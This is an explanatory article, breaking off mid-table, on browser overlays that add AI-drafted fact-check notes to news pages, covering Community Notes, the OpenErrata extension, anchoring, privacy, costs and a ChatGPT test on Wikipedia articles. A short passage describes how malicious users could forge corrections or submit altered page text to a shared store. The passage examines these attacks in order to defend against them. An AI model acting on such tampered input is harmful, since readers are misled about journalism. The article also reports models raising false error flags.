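# Fact-checking overlays on news articles: notes written by language models and approved by readers

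## What a fact-checking overlay for news articles is

A fact-checking overlay is a layer of short notes that a reader's own software adds to a news page without the publisher's involvement. A small card next to a doubtful sentence gives a correction or a fact the reporter left out, with links to the evidence. The software is usually a browser extension, a small program that people install in a browser such as Chrome or Firefox. In newer designs, a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, researches and drafts the notes.

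Nobody yet runs this kind of overlay on news articles at scale. The closest widely used system is Community Notes, a programme on the social network X (formerly Twitter) in which volunteers, and lately AI accounts, propose notes on misleading posts and other volunteers vote on them. Proposals for news overlays borrow heavily from it.

Whatever the design, an overlay has five jobs:

1. Pick the articles to check, and the claims within each article.
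2. Research those claims.
3. Write a note where the research turns up an error or an omission.
4. Decide which notes readers get to see.
5. Store the notes and display them in the right place on the page.

Language models have made fact-checking notes much easier to research and write. Deciding which notes to show is sensitive, because whoever decides is telling readers what to think of somebody else's journalism, so readers vote on which ones appear. This choice largely determines how much good the notes can do.

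### What the software does

A language model on its own produces text from patterns in its training data. That data stops at a certain date, and the model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Web search partly fixes both problems. The model reads the article and writes search queries, a separate program runs them and returns the pages, and the model reads those and searches again if they don't settle the question. It then writes an answer with links. Search is essential for news because the events are often newer than the training data. Readers can use the links to check the answer, which is worth doing because a link can lead to a real page that does not support the sentence it follows.

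The browser side is older and simpler. An extension can include content scripts, which can read the pages a browser visits, change them and pass information to the rest of the extension, according to Chrome for Developers' *Content scripts*. MDN's *Modify a web page* lists the typical changes: restyling a page, hiding parts of it and inserting new elements. The developer can also specify which pages the scripts run on by giving a pattern of web addresses, such as one that matches every article on a newspaper's site. The changes happen only in the reader's browser, so the publisher's copy stays the same and readers without the extension see no notes.

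Researchers have already built parts of such an overlay. *Verify as You Go* (2026) presents Aletheia, an extension that retrieves evidence, has a language model explain a verdict in plain words, and gives users a hub to discuss disputed content. *PageGuide* (2026) tested a related extension that answers questions about a page and highlights the supporting passage on the page itself. Among 92 users, accuracy in verifying answers rose from 65% to 77%, and the time taken fell from 73 seconds to 67. These users were checking an AI system's answers, so the result supports showing evidence in place but doesn't establish whether notes on news articles would be accurate.

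### Community Notes in outline

Social networks used to leave decisions about misleading posts to their own staff or to professional fact-checkers. In *The Making of Community Notes*, a 2024 interview with the team behind the programme, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues describe three problems with this: a check could take several days, small teams could not cover the volume, and many users did not want a technology or media company making these decisions. Twitter began a pilot with volunteers in January 2021, under the name Birdwatch, and opened the notes to users worldwide in December 2022.

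A contributor writes a note on a post and cites sources. Other contributors then rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. To determine whether the note is shown, the software applies a bridging rule, which favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with one another. It identifies these people from their past ratings, without asking about their politics. The pilot started with a simple supermajority rule, under which a note needed 84% helpful votes.

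A note has one of three statuses. It starts as "needs more ratings", when only contributors can see it (Mohammadi et al., 2026). If it passes the bridging rule, it becomes "helpful" and everybody sees it under the post. If raters on the whole reject it, it becomes "not helpful" and stays hidden. New ratings can change a note's status until X locks it two weeks after the note is created.

Most notes never leave the first state. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 437,396 notes written up to mid-2024 and found that 10.0% ever appeared in public. Of those, 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared. According to the newest figures, from Laprevotte (2026) in *Needs More Ratings*, X publishes 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post, when most misleading posts are past their peak audience. Since July 2025, X has also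 let outsiders run AI note writers, which are automated accounts that use a language model to research posts and propose notes. People vote on these notes in the same way as on notes written by humans.

Other platforms have copied the arrangement with changes. Meta's *Community Notes* describes the version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and *Beyond Community Notes* (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares it with those of X, TikTok and YouTube. All four use some form of bridging, but YouTube pays third parties to rate notes, while the other three rely on users.

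### False statements and missing context

In early 2021 the Chicago Tribune ran a story headlined "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", followed by "CDC is investigating why". The doctor was Gregory Michael, a 56-year-old obstetrician in Miami Beach. He received Pfizer's vaccine on 18 December 2020 and died on 3 January. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, was indeed investigating his death.

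So a checker who tests each claim against the evidence finds nothing to correct. A false statement is a claim that reliable evidence contradicts, and the Tribune would have made one if it had reported that the CDC blamed the vaccine. The actual headline was missing context, meaning that it left out a fact readers needed to avoid drawing a false conclusion from true statements. Many people who saw it probably concluded that the vaccine killed a healthy man, although nobody had evidence at that point that it did.

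*What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a test for news previews, the headline and picture that people see on social media. The test compares what a reader understands from the preview alone with what the full article supports. If the difference substantially changes what kind of event the reader thinks took place, or what follows from it, the preview is misleading, even if every word in it is correct. The Tribune headline fails the test because the body of the article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain. Other omissions are harder to catch because the missing fact appears nowhere in the article, and a checker has to know to look for it.

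In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how much harm accurate content can do. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes their method. They showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine-related stories and measured how each one changed people's intention to get vaccinated. A separate group rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. The only reliable predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harms health, and this held whether or not the headline was true. The researchers used these results to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that circulated widely on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, and combined each prediction with the number of people who had viewed the link.

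They estimated that vaccine-sceptical content that fact-checkers had not flagged lowered vaccination intentions 46 times as much as flagged falsehoods did. CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from the University of Minnesota, gives the reductions as 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user for the unflagged content and 0.05 for the flagged falsehoods.

Exposure drives nearly all of this. One view of a flagged falsehood did more damage than one view of an unflagged story, but the falsehoods drew only 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine-related links. A rough calculation reproduces the smaller figure for harm. Spread over about 233 million American users, 8.7 million views come to about 0.04 views each. Seeing a false claim lowered vaccination intentions by about 1.5 points, so the average effect was around 0.06 points per user. The Tribune headline alone had 54.9 million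 views, more than six times the total for all flagged content, so it needed only about a sixth of the effect per view to do as much harm as all the flagged links combined.

The factor of 46 is extrapolated from survey experiments and describes only stated intentions. The researchers' further estimate, that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated, is exploratory. The larger group also includes all unflagged content that cast doubt on the vaccine, even fair stories about a real side effect, and notes could not and should not have undone all of its effect. When choosing which articles to check, though, it still seems likely that an overlay that looks for outright falsehoods on fringe sites would miss most of the problem, and a suggestive headline in a large newspaper may deserve attention first.

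More than 90% of people browsing social media read nothing beyond the headline, according to Walsh in *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news*. An overlay that puts its notes only on the article page would have reached only the minority who clicked, and those readers could find the uncertainty in the text anyway. An extension can alter a Facebook page as easily as a newspaper's, so a note could in principle sit under the headline in the feed, though only people who had installed the extension would see it.

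### The note the headline needed

In January 2021 a careful note writer had two useful things to go on. NBC Miami's *Health Experts Investigate Doctor Who Died Weeks After Receiving Covid Vaccine* reported that there was no medical or scientific evidence so far that the vaccine had triggered the death, and that the CDC's investigation was routine. Snopes' *Did COVID-19 Vaccination Cause Dr. Gregory Michael’s Death?* (2021), a fact-check of 20 January, added that other drugs and vaccines had in extremely rare cases caused the same condition, and treated the scientific debate as legitimate. That rules out the most tempting note. "The vaccine did not cause this death" would have been as unsupported as the impression it was meant to correct. A defensible version might run:

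> Dr Gregory Michael died of immune thrombocytopenia (ITP), a disorder in which the immune system attacks the platelets that let blood clot. Investigators have not established whether the vaccine contributed, and so far there is no medical or scientific evidence that it did. Other vaccines and drugs have caused ITP in extremely rare cases. Sources: NBC Miami; Snopes, 20 January 2021.

*GitSearch* (2026), a paper on generating community notes, includes a checklist for human judges that fits this case well. Judges check whether the note is factually correct, whether its sources exist and directly support it, and whether it is relevant, complete, neutral in its language and limited to what the post needs. The draft does reasonably well on all of these except completeness. A better-researched note would also say how often unvaccinated people get ITP, because without that rate, one death among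 all the people vaccinated is hard to interpret.

The draft also avoids calling the headline misleading. The first mock-up of Community Notes was an orange box headed "This is misleading information". The team dropped that wording, and its members still avoid the phrase "fact check", because they think people trust a note more when it supplies information and lets them draw their own conclusions. The team also dropped authors' names because contributors did not want to be named under a president's post. Notes turned out to work better when they relied on their sources rather than on a named author.

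Then the facts moved. In April the medical examiner's office classed the death as natural, from complications of ITP, with no medical certainty that the shot had caused the disorder, as Local 10's *Coroner* (2021) reported. The Miami Herald noted that it remained unclear whether the death was directly connected to the vaccine. The note would have needed a second version:

> The Miami-Dade medical examiner concluded in April 2021 that Dr Michael died of complications of immune thrombocytopenia and classed the death as natural. There is no medical certainty that the vaccine caused the disorder, and a connection remains unclear. Sources: Local 10; Miami Herald.

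An overlay that saved the January note and never rechecked it would have kept showing readers an outdated note about an open investigation. Anyone who stores notes therefore has to decide when to redo them.

### "Community notes for everything"

Forethought's *Design Sketches*, published on 25 December 2025, gives the clearest statement of the proposal to take this model beyond social networks. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how society will handle advanced AI, and the piece sketches five tools for helping people work out what to trust. One of them, "community notes for everything", would add context to claims across the whole internet. When a reader meets a questionable claim, a small card appears in the text with brief context, caveats and links to a longer report. In the mock-up, an article blames data centres for a water crisis, and an orange card explains that agriculture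 contaminated the water. Buttons on the card let the reader ask for more information or rate the note.

AI systems would write the notes. The design is more original in how it chooses which notes to show. On X, most of the audience has gone by the time readers have voted on a note. Forethought therefore proposes using classifiers (programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new cases) to predict whether a large consensus of readers will find a note helpful. They would take into account where the content appears, and hence who is likely to be reading. A note with a good enough prediction would go live at once, and readers' actual reactions would then serve as the ground truth for judging the classifier.

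Predicting readers' approval is a sensible answer to the delay, and on X a classifier can be trained on plenty of data, such as the 35 million ratings in the dataset that Chuai and colleagues used. A newspaper's site has no ratings, so a classifier for news would have to start from votes on social media posts. If few readers vote on the articles themselves, there will be little evidence of where it goes wrong. Approval also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Baxter and colleagues argue that people who strongly disagree with each other tend to agree on a note only when it is also accurate. Their claim is about human voters reading a note, so predicted approval is evidence of accuracy only as far as the predictions are correct.

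Writers at Forethought expect adoption and trust to be bigger obstacles than the technology. They estimate that notes cost cents per tweet, which is trivial for anything with thousands of readers, and point to bots on X whose notes people already find helpful. They are unsure whether people will adopt such a tool broadly, and whether people will trust good versions without also trusting distorted ones. The tools are most valuable when they reach many people, but most people won't care enough to look for them. The writers therefore suggest building the notes into platforms and browsers that people already use, or serving experts whose judgement others rely on. Adoption also matters because they expect most of the benefit to come from people changing what they publish once misleading readers has visible consequences. A newspaper has little reason to soften a headline over a note that only a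 few hundred people can see.

The same piece describes a second tool, "rhetoric highlighting", that is easy to confuse with an overlay of notes. It would screen everything a person reads and gently underline emotionally loaded language, insinuation, logical fallacies, buried assumptions or selective quotation, each with a one-line explanation. *Skeptik* (2025) presents a working extension that marks possible fallacies in online news with phrases like "This may be an example of..." and leaves the judgement to the reader. Because this kind of highlighting is about style and reasoning, it can flag loaded words in an accurate article and miss factual errors in a calm one. The Tribune headline contains no fallacy and hardly an emotive word, so a highlighter might flag the insinuation but could not tell the reader what investigators had found. The two tools overlap on citations, since Forethought's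 highlighter would also check whether an article misrepresents the work it cites. Forethought's suggestion to mark up articles from major news publications appears under rhetoric highlighting, not community notes.

### How an article differs from a post

Experience with notes so far comes almost entirely from social media posts. A post is short and usually makes one point, so one note can cover the whole post, and all four platforms in the comparison by Lloyd and colleagues show at most one note per post. A news article may contain dozens of claims, so the overlay has to choose which ones to address and anchor each note to an exact passage. YouTube comes closest to this by letting contributors tie a note to a moment in a video. Rating also takes longer for articles, because someone voting on a note about paragraph three should know whether paragraph nine already supplies the missing fact.

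Articles also change as newsrooms update developing stories, rewrite headlines and correct mistakes, sometimes within minutes. A note can then end up attached to an article that no longer contains the disputed sentence. X's rules are better suited to text that changes less. Writers cannot edit a note after submitting it, and X locks the note's status after two weeks. On that timetable, the status of a note on the Tribune headline would have been locked about two months before the medical examiner's finding.

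Getting an article's text is a problem. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool inside a plugin with more than 140,000 users. The tool's main engineering challenge, according to the paper, is that social media and news sites often change their structure and limit access. Paywalls make this worse because a subscriber's browser holds the full article, while a model running on a server may get only the opening paragraphs, and a volunteer without a subscription cannot check whether a note is fair.

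A newspaper's page also has no voting system. According to Lloyd and colleagues, one defining feature of systems like Community Notes is that the platform builds and runs them. X can therefore show proposed notes to its pool of raters, display a successful note on every re-share, and notify people who engaged with the post before the note appeared. X also lets the author of a post request additional review of a note. The publisher provides none of this for an overlay. The overlay's operator has to recruit raters, persuade them to install the software, and find enough of them reading the same article. The raters also have to be people who usually disagree with each other, and a single newspaper may not have such a mix of readers.

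## OpenErrata, an extension that checks a page once and stores the result

OpenErrata, a browser extension that appeared in February 2026, avoids the need to find raters by showing readers whatever a language model finds, without a vote. It saves the result for everyone who opens the same page later. Dean Valentine, who posts as lc on LessWrong, a forum for long essays on reasoning and AI, developed the extension and published it through a company called ZeroPath. OpenErrata does not cover newspapers, but it does most of what an overlay does, and its first users argued in public about how well it works.

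### From one reader's check to everyone's

A check starts when a reader opens a post and supplies an OpenAI API key, a code that lets software use OpenAI's models and bills the reader's account. The model receives the full text of the post, picks out doubtful claims, searches the web for evidence and returns a list of verdicts, each with the exact passage it concerns. OpenErrata saves this list. When the next reader opens the post, the extension fetches the list and underlines in red each passage that the model judged incorrect. Hovering over the underline shows a short summary, and clicking opens the full reasoning with links. Readers without a key can see these results but can't start a check. Popular posts are queued for checking, according to ZeroPath's *OpenErrata*, the listing in Chrome's extension store. Anyone can inspect the prompt, the reasoning and the sources behind each check.

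OpenErrata does all its research in a single agentic call, a session in which the model decides what to look up and when to stop. Many other automated fact-checkers split a text into claims and check each one separately. According to the project's documentation, OpenErrata doesn't do this because a claim's meaning often depends on the paragraphs around it ("the figure has doubled since then" can't be checked in isolation), and because one long session needs fewer exchanges between the program and the model.

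A LessWrong commenter who had tried to build something similar for a blog's comment section thought that using a single session was a mistake. The commenter suggested having the model list the statements, giving each one to a separate agent that also sees the whole text, and having another agent double-check every finding, with a bias towards not flagging an error. The commenter conceded that this costs more. It would address an obvious weakness of the single session, in which only the model that flags an error checks whether it is one.

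OpenErrata shows nothing on pages without findings. ZeroPath wants the extension to stay out of the reader's way, and the extension flags only claims with concrete evidence against them, leaving out jokes, ambiguous wording and disputed claims. This is sensible for an essay forum, but it has two drawbacks for news. A page without underlines looks the same whether the model found nothing or nobody checked it. And a tool that looks only for incorrect claims would not have flagged the Chicago Tribune's vaccine headline, because every word of it was true. One commenter wondered whether the model could also add background, such as a link to the study behind a news report, but worried that this would expand the project too much.

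The first version took lc five days to build. By version 0.3.3, the extension covered LessWrong, Substack newsletters, Wikipedia and, according to the store listing, "sort of" X. It had switched from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and displayed each correction as soon as the model made it, whereas earlier versions waited until the end. Changes to the prompt and workflow were meant to reduce false positives (correct statements flagged as errors) and keep corrections more stable when an author updated a post. People can also search the corrections on a website.

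Very few people have used OpenErrata. The Chrome store showed 19 users in April 2026, not counting people who used the Firefox version or visited the website. As of September 2026, the newer posts on Valentine's LessWrong profile are about other subjects. OpenErrata is therefore useful mainly as a design people can inspect, and it provides no evidence of demand.

### What the first users complained about

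The launch post showed corrections to recent LessWrong and Substack articles, and lc was surprised at how many of the articles seemed to contain at least one or two errors. One correction was to Valentine's own post of 19 February 2026, which opened with an announcement that XBOW, an AI security company, had made "almost one year ago". OpenErrata corrected this because the announcement dated from 24 June 2025, about eight months before the post. A commenter called the correction borderline pedantry, since the timing made no difference to the post's argument, and suggested using a better example if lc was trying to sell the tool. lc replied that it had been left in on purpose, to give an accurate picture of the output.

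The correction is accurate but makes a poor note. A model that looks only for incorrect claims will flag trivial errors too, so a news overlay would also need a threshold for importance. Otherwise readers will see a red line under a rounded number as often as under a serious mistake, and will probably learn to ignore both.

A different user saw OpenErrata dispute a post that said a study had come out "earlier this month". The study appeared on 12 November 2025, and the tool dated the post to 16 January 2026, but the post actually went up on 3 December. The phrase was wrong on the true date too, though few readers need a note about a three-week gap. lc thought the likely cause was a bug in how the extension read the page, in which case a smarter model would not have helped. The extension could easily make this kind of mistake on news pages, which often carry a publication date, an update time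 and the dates of related stories. The same user had earlier used OpenErrata to catch an apparent error that had already slightly changed their mind. They had then seen the tool make one big mistake and, at that point, before the date error, still thought it good enough to maybe be useful.

In other cases, the model missed context that was on the page. One author defended a disputed sentence by pointing to the graph just below it, which the model apparently couldn't see. In a post about Japan, OpenErrata disputed a statement about heirs giving unwanted property to the state, and a critic replied that the next sentence covered the point. Evidently the model doesn't always use all of the text it is given. Another of its findings on the Japan post, which lc left there as a comment, did lead to a correction.

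The same critic raised a more serious objection, that wrong corrections burden authors. Before the launch, lc had posted one of the model's findings as a public comment to GeneSmith, another LessWrong writer, and asked whether it was accurate. GeneSmith replied that it wasn't. The critic argued that this had forced GeneSmith to spend time replying or else appear to ignore valid criticism, and that a private message would have been enough. The critic also warned that if many people used the tool this way, authors would start blocking them, much as some software projects and magazines have closed submissions. In response, lc said that the comment was only a question, posted to test a brand-new product.

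That defence is reasonable for a question in a comment thread, but not for a red underline, which shows the model's verdict to every reader who has the extension. An author who hasn't installed it may never know about the underline.

The two also disagreed about what the launch examples proved. lc said they were the first few corrections after version 0.1 was ready, and that earlier ones had been just as good. The critic answered that starting the count after a known failure is still cherry-picking. As lc pointed out, anyone can draw a random sample of the checks through a public interface. Grading such a sample would settle the question.

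Some commenters doubted that LessWrong was a good place to start, because its posts are often about new ideas and language models tend to treat anything unusual as doubtful. One recalled that ChatGPT had called a surgery "probably not" possible after the commenter had already had it. A scoop could run into the same problem, since at first nobody else has reported it. Another commenter had instead seen models accept what they found too readily, and said an odd page early in the search results could skew the whole check.

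Several people proposed ways to catch bad corrections:

- **Appeals.** One of lc's ideas was an appeal process run entirely by AI, in which people could argue that a correction was wrong or report an error the tool had missed. Authors would at least have somewhere to go. They would still have to do the arguing, and a model that hears the appeal may share the blind spots of the one that made the mistake.
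- **Votes.** Readers would agree or disagree with each correction, and could choose to hide those that others had rejected.
- **Competing checkers.** Anyone could submit a checking process. It would start with a low reputation and gain more through votes, scored with something like the bridging rule. This appealed to lc, who would also test the rival checkers on benchmarks.

OpenErrata has 19 users, too few for voting to work. A benchmark is more practical for a small project because a few careful people can grade a set of articles once, then use the graded set to test every checker.

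### One run is only a sample

When lc deleted a saved check and ran it again, the model often found different errors, and the new ones were valid too. A stored check therefore contains only some of an article's errors, and every later reader sees the same ones.

Extra runs would catch more errors. Suppose, for illustration, that each run has a 50% chance of catching any given error and that runs are independent. Two runs would then catch 75% of errors, and three would catch 87.5%. In practice the gains would be smaller, because an error that is hard to spot in one run is probably hard to spot in the next.

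Mistaken flags accumulate in the same way. If a run has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a particular sentence, three runs have a 27% chance of flagging it at least once. The operator could instead show only the flags that at least two of the three runs agree on. That lowers the chance of a wrong flag on that sentence to about 3%, while the chance of catching a real error stays at 50%, the same as for one run. So for three times the money, the operator could either catch far more errors or raise far fewer false alarms. The second option looks better for news, because a false alarm in a shared store reaches everybody.

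### Recognising the article and finding the passage

To reuse a check, an overlay has to recognise that two readers are looking at the same article. The simplest way is to store the check under the page's web address, but addresses change. A developer at Drupal, a system for running websites, gave the example of a blogger editing a post's title, which changes the address and separates the post from its existing annotations. Newspapers also run the same agency story under many addresses, and each copy would need its own check.

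The alternative is to identify an article by a fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the text. Identical texts produce identical codes, so one check could serve every newspaper that ran an agency story unaltered. But the code changes completely if someone adds a comma, or if the program wrongly includes text that isn't part of the article. OpenErrata adds websites one at a time mostly to save money, because lc did not want something like a new comment on a page to trigger another paid check. A news overlay would probably use the address to find the article and a fingerprint of each paragraph to detect changes.

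After an edit, it is safer to check the whole article again than only the paragraph that changed, because a new sentence at the end may supply the fact that a note on the headline was written to add. Fingerprints also can't detect a change in the evidence. The Tribune's headline could have stayed the same even after the medical examiner reached a conclusion. Each stored check therefore needs to expire, perhaps after a few hours for breaking news and after months for an article about history.

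Once the overlay has the right article, it must anchor each note to the right words. Sanderson, Ciccarese and Young (2017), in *Web Annotation Data Model*, set out a standard format for this on behalf of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains the web's technical standards. An annotation has a body, such as the text of a note, and a target, which is whatever the note is about. To pick out a passage, it can use a text quote selector. This records the quoted words along with some of the text immediately before and after them, which, as Apache explains in the documentation for its annotation software, distinguishes between several copies of the same words. With the field names from a W3C example, a selector for the Tribune headline might contain:

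- **prefix:** "A healthy doctor"
- **exact:** "died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine"
- **suffix:** "CDC is investigating why"

Hypothesis, a tool for annotating web pages, has dealt with changing pages for years. Hypothesis' *Fuzzy Anchoring* describes how the tool finds a passage again. The tool compares the words at the saved character position with the saved quote, which works if the site has changed its layout but not its text. If the words don't match, it searches near that position for text that roughly resembles the quote and its saved surrounding text.

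When a publisher deletes a whole paragraph, no method can find the annotated passage. Hypothesis' *Showing Orphaned Annotations* calls the annotation an "orphan". The software used to hide orphans, but now keeps them in a separate category with the original words struck through, according to Hypothesis' *What are Unanchored Annotations?*. Of 20,953 highlighted passages in Hypothesis, about 22% no longer matched the live page, and web archives held a usable copy for only 12% of those, which left roughly 19% of all the annotations with no text to attach to. An overlay can guard against this loss by saving a copy of the passage when it makes the check.

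Approximate matching is riskier for corrections than for ordinary comments. If a newspaper changes "the vaccine caused his death" to "it is unclear whether the vaccine caused his death", most of the words stay the same, so the program still finds a match and puts the old correction beside a sentence that is now right. An overlay should hide a note whenever the match is inexact and show it again only after a new check.

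### Who learns what people read, and who can write to the store

To show notes automatically, the extension must check whether the store has any for the page being read. If it sends the address of every page to a server, the operator can compile a list of what each person reads. ZeroPath discloses that OpenErrata handles users' location and website content, and says it does not sell the data to third parties outside approved uses. The exposure is limited while the extension covers only a few sites, but a record of someone's news reading could reveal their politics, their health worries and where they are thinking of moving.

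sideproof, an extension for checking news with one listed user, avoids most of this. It identifies checkable claims inside the browser and sends out only the claim that the reader clicks on, with or without the surrounding text. But if nothing leaves the browser until the reader clicks, the reader can't learn that the store already holds a correction.

The browser can reveal less about what the reader opened by sending only the beginning of a fingerprint in place of the address. A full fingerprint would identify any article in the store, because the operator can calculate the fingerprint of every article there and look for a match. If the store covers a million articles and the browser sends the first ten binary digits, which have 1,024 possible values, around 1,000 articles share each value. The server returns the notes for all of them, and the browser picks out the right ones. If one article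 in ten has notes, at a kilobyte each, a lookup returns about 100 kilobytes, which is manageable. The operator learns only that the reader opened one of a large group of pages, although it could still guess which one if one article in the group is far more popular than the rest.

Such privacy would rule out some useful features. Forethought's sketch also appeared on a forum as *Some tools for collective epistemics* (Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut, 2026), where the commenter mako yass suggested showing how many other users of an extension had viewed a page. Readers would then know how many people could have corrected it. But this requires counting the visits to each page, which the lookup method above is designed to prevent.

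Who can add to the store matters even more. One LessWrong commenter asked how OpenErrata would handle malicious users who tampered with the prompt or the response. If the reader's own computer ran the check and uploaded the result, a partisan could invent a correction and other readers would take it for the model's work. Running the model on the operator's server prevents this, but readers who contribute a key have to trust the operator with it.

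If the reader's browser supplies the article text, someone could also alter the page first and obtain a genuine check of a fake article. The server could fetch its own copy for comparison, except where a paywall blocks it, or wait until several unconnected readers have sent the same text. ZeroPath publishes the prompts and reasoning, which makes fraud easier to trace once somebody looks. OpenErrata's open-source licence also lets any group run its own server, so people who distrust ZeroPath can keep a separate store, though they would then share each check among fewer readers.

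### What a shared check costs

Forethought's estimate of 1 to 10 cents per tweet rests on the very rough assumption that the model produces 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each one. Checking everything a person reads is far more expensive. Someone who spends two minutes on a page of 20 sentences reads 600 sentences in an hour. With five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens per call, that hour takes 3 million tokens, which Forethought estimated would cost at least $1, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars, at late-2025 prices. This is only a loose guide to the cost of fact-checking, because the estimate is for highlighting rhetoric, five calls per sentence is probably excessive, and fact-checking also involves web searches.

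On the same assumptions, checking a three-page article takes 300,000 tokens. This would cost 10 cents if an hour of reading costs $1, and $10 if an hour costs $100. The table uses $1 per check as a round number. The last column is for a more careful operator, who runs the check three times on the original article and three times after each of four edits, for a total of $15.

| Extension users who open the article | One $1 check, per reader | $15 of checks, per reader |
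|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 cents | $1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 cents | 1.5 cents |
| 100,000 | 0.001 cents | 0.015 cents |

Even the careful version is cheap per reader for an article with a large audience, but only readers who have the extension can share the cost. If one reader in a thousand has it, an article with 100,000 readers has 100 people to split the cost of a single $1 run, at 1 cent each. OpenErrata has 19 users, so a $1 check costs more than 5 cents per user even if all of them read the same post.

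An operator can improve these odds by concentrating on popular pages. *LLM-based Fact Checking for Popular Posts?*, a 2025 proposal for LessWrong, favoured checking the most-read posts because covering the rest might cost too much, and suggested letting authors run the check before they publish. Henry Stanley, who was working on his own community-notes extension, similarly suggested in a comment to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues that a core group could start with a small set of pages, such as the top 20 posts on the technology forum Hacker News, so that contributors' notes would have some chance of being seen.

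In OpenErrata, the reader who starts a check pays for it, and later readers see the result for free. Most people will therefore prefer to wait for somebody else to pay. One commenter suggested that later readers could reimburse the person who paid. For news, it would be simpler for the operator to pay for all checks out of donations or subscriptions.

Sharing the stored result doesn't shorten the first reader's wait. lc estimates that a really good, sourced answer took about five minutes for most mid-length posts. At Forethought's reading speed, the person who triggered the check has read another two and a half pages by then and may have closed the tab. Showing corrections as they arrive helps somewhat. The delay matters little for the audience as a whole. If 100,000 people read an article at an even rate over 24 hours, about 350 of them arrive in the first five minutes, though more of a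 real audience would arrive early. Notes on X, by comparison, take 26 hours on average.

However, the five minutes begin only when someone starts a check, which may never happen if there are few users. An operator with money could check every article in selected newspapers as soon as it appears. At $1 per article, checking a paper that publishes 200 articles a day would cost $200 a day, not counting re-checks.

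### Tools that wait for a question

Other extensions run a check only when the reader asks. The Decoder's *Wikipedia's new Chrome extension fact-checks the web with ChatGPT* describes "Citation Needed", an experimental extension built by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Users enter their own OpenAI key and select a sentence. The extension finds relevant Wikipedia passages, and ChatGPT assesses whether they support the claim. Another extension, *Fact-Check*, checks an entire article when the reader clicks, and colours its claims as accurate, false, misleading or unverifiable. It reuses its results when the same reader returns to a page, but has to check the page again when a different reader asks.

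"Is this true?", an extension that nathanpmyoung (2025) introduced in a Substack post, lets readers check a sentence in three clicks. The reader highlights the sentence, right-clicks and chooses the question from a menu. The extension sends the sentence to Perplexity, an AI search service, and shows some context and one of four labels: "almost certainly true", "requires more context", "I don't know" or "recommended context". Sentences get "recommended context" if they seem clearly wrong or leave out something vital. There is no "false" label. The developer had never seen a fact-checking service without some glaring errors, and expected people to really hate it if the tool confidently called a true statement false.

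Answering only on request avoids several of OpenErrata's problems. If an answer is wrong, only the person who asked sees it, so no author has to rebut it in public. Nobody needs to protect a shared store, and the tool can work without reporting every page a person opens. ("Is this true?" still asked for permission to read data on all web pages, because that was the quickest way to build it.) But each reader, or someone on their behalf, has to pay for the same research again.

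The bigger drawback is that readers have to be suspicious before they ask. Many people who saw the Tribune headline probably thought they understood it and would have scrolled on without highlighting anything.

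## How reliably language models find errors and missing context in whole articles

In October 2025, a Wikipedia editor began asking ChatGPT once a day to find an error in that day's featured article on the encyclopedia's main page. Featured status is Wikipedia's highest quality rating, and only 0.1% of its articles have earned it, through a review for accuracy, neutrality, completeness and style. Bayer's *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* reports valid errors in 28 of the 31 articles checked in the first month. The Signpost, a newspaper written by and for Wikipedia's editors, published the results in December 2025.

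The prompt was "Find at least one error in this Wikipedia page", followed by a link. The model was ChatGPT 5 in "Extended Thinking" mode, which searches the web and reasons for some time before answering. Bayer, who has made more than 50,000 edits since 2003, checked every alleged error, often after reading up on the subject. Bayer then fixed all but a few of the real ones, without using ChatGPT's wording.

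Some of the errors would have misled readers. The article on the African striped weasel said that the animal refuses reptiles and invertebrates even when hungry, but reference works list snakes and insects in its diet. A summary panel gave a New York skyscraper 70 floors instead of 67, apparently because of unnoticed vandalism in 2020. A copy-editor introduced the error in an article on a 2019 snooker tournament by changing "foul shots" to "four snookers" only a week before the article reached the main page. Bayer also tried one article on German Wikipedia, where ChatGPT found two figures that had been wrong by a factor of 1,000 for more than 11 years.

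Other findings were trivial, such as a critic's surname with an extra "i". Bayer considered a few findings nitpicky but the vast majority serious. Another editor, Wehwalt, disputed one of them. The article on the British fourpence said that it had the same diameter as the threepence and that the two coins "could not co-exist". ChatGPT flagged this because both had circulated for about a decade, and Bayer rewrote the sentence. Wehwalt replied that the original was a fair way of putting it, and that the new version expressed a doubt that wasn't in the source. If Wehwalt is right, the total falls to 27 of 31, and a false alarm led Bayer to make a correct article slightly worse.

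### The effect of asking for at least one error

The prompt in Bayer's test presupposes an error, so a model that follows instructions will report something even about a flawless article. An overlay would run on thousands of articles that nobody has reason to doubt, so its operator needs to know how often the model correctly reports no errors, which the test doesn't measure. A better version would allow the answer "no errors" and include articles that experts had already corrected.

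The test also gives no estimate of how many errors ChatGPT missed, because nobody knows how many the 31 articles contained and the model usually stopped after finding one or two. The 90% figure therefore depends on the number of errors in Wikipedia at least as much as on ChatGPT's ability to find them. It is also only a rough measure of Wikipedia's accuracy, because the editors who schedule the main page aim for variety and, as one of Bayer's critics pointed out, the sample leaned towards recently promoted articles.

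Bayer's table of verdicts does allow a count of wrong findings. It covers 56 findings:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Valid, and Bayer corrected the article | 35 |
| Valid, but Bayer left the article as it was | 3 |
| Wrong | 13 |
| Inconclusive | 4 |
| Not applicable | 1 |

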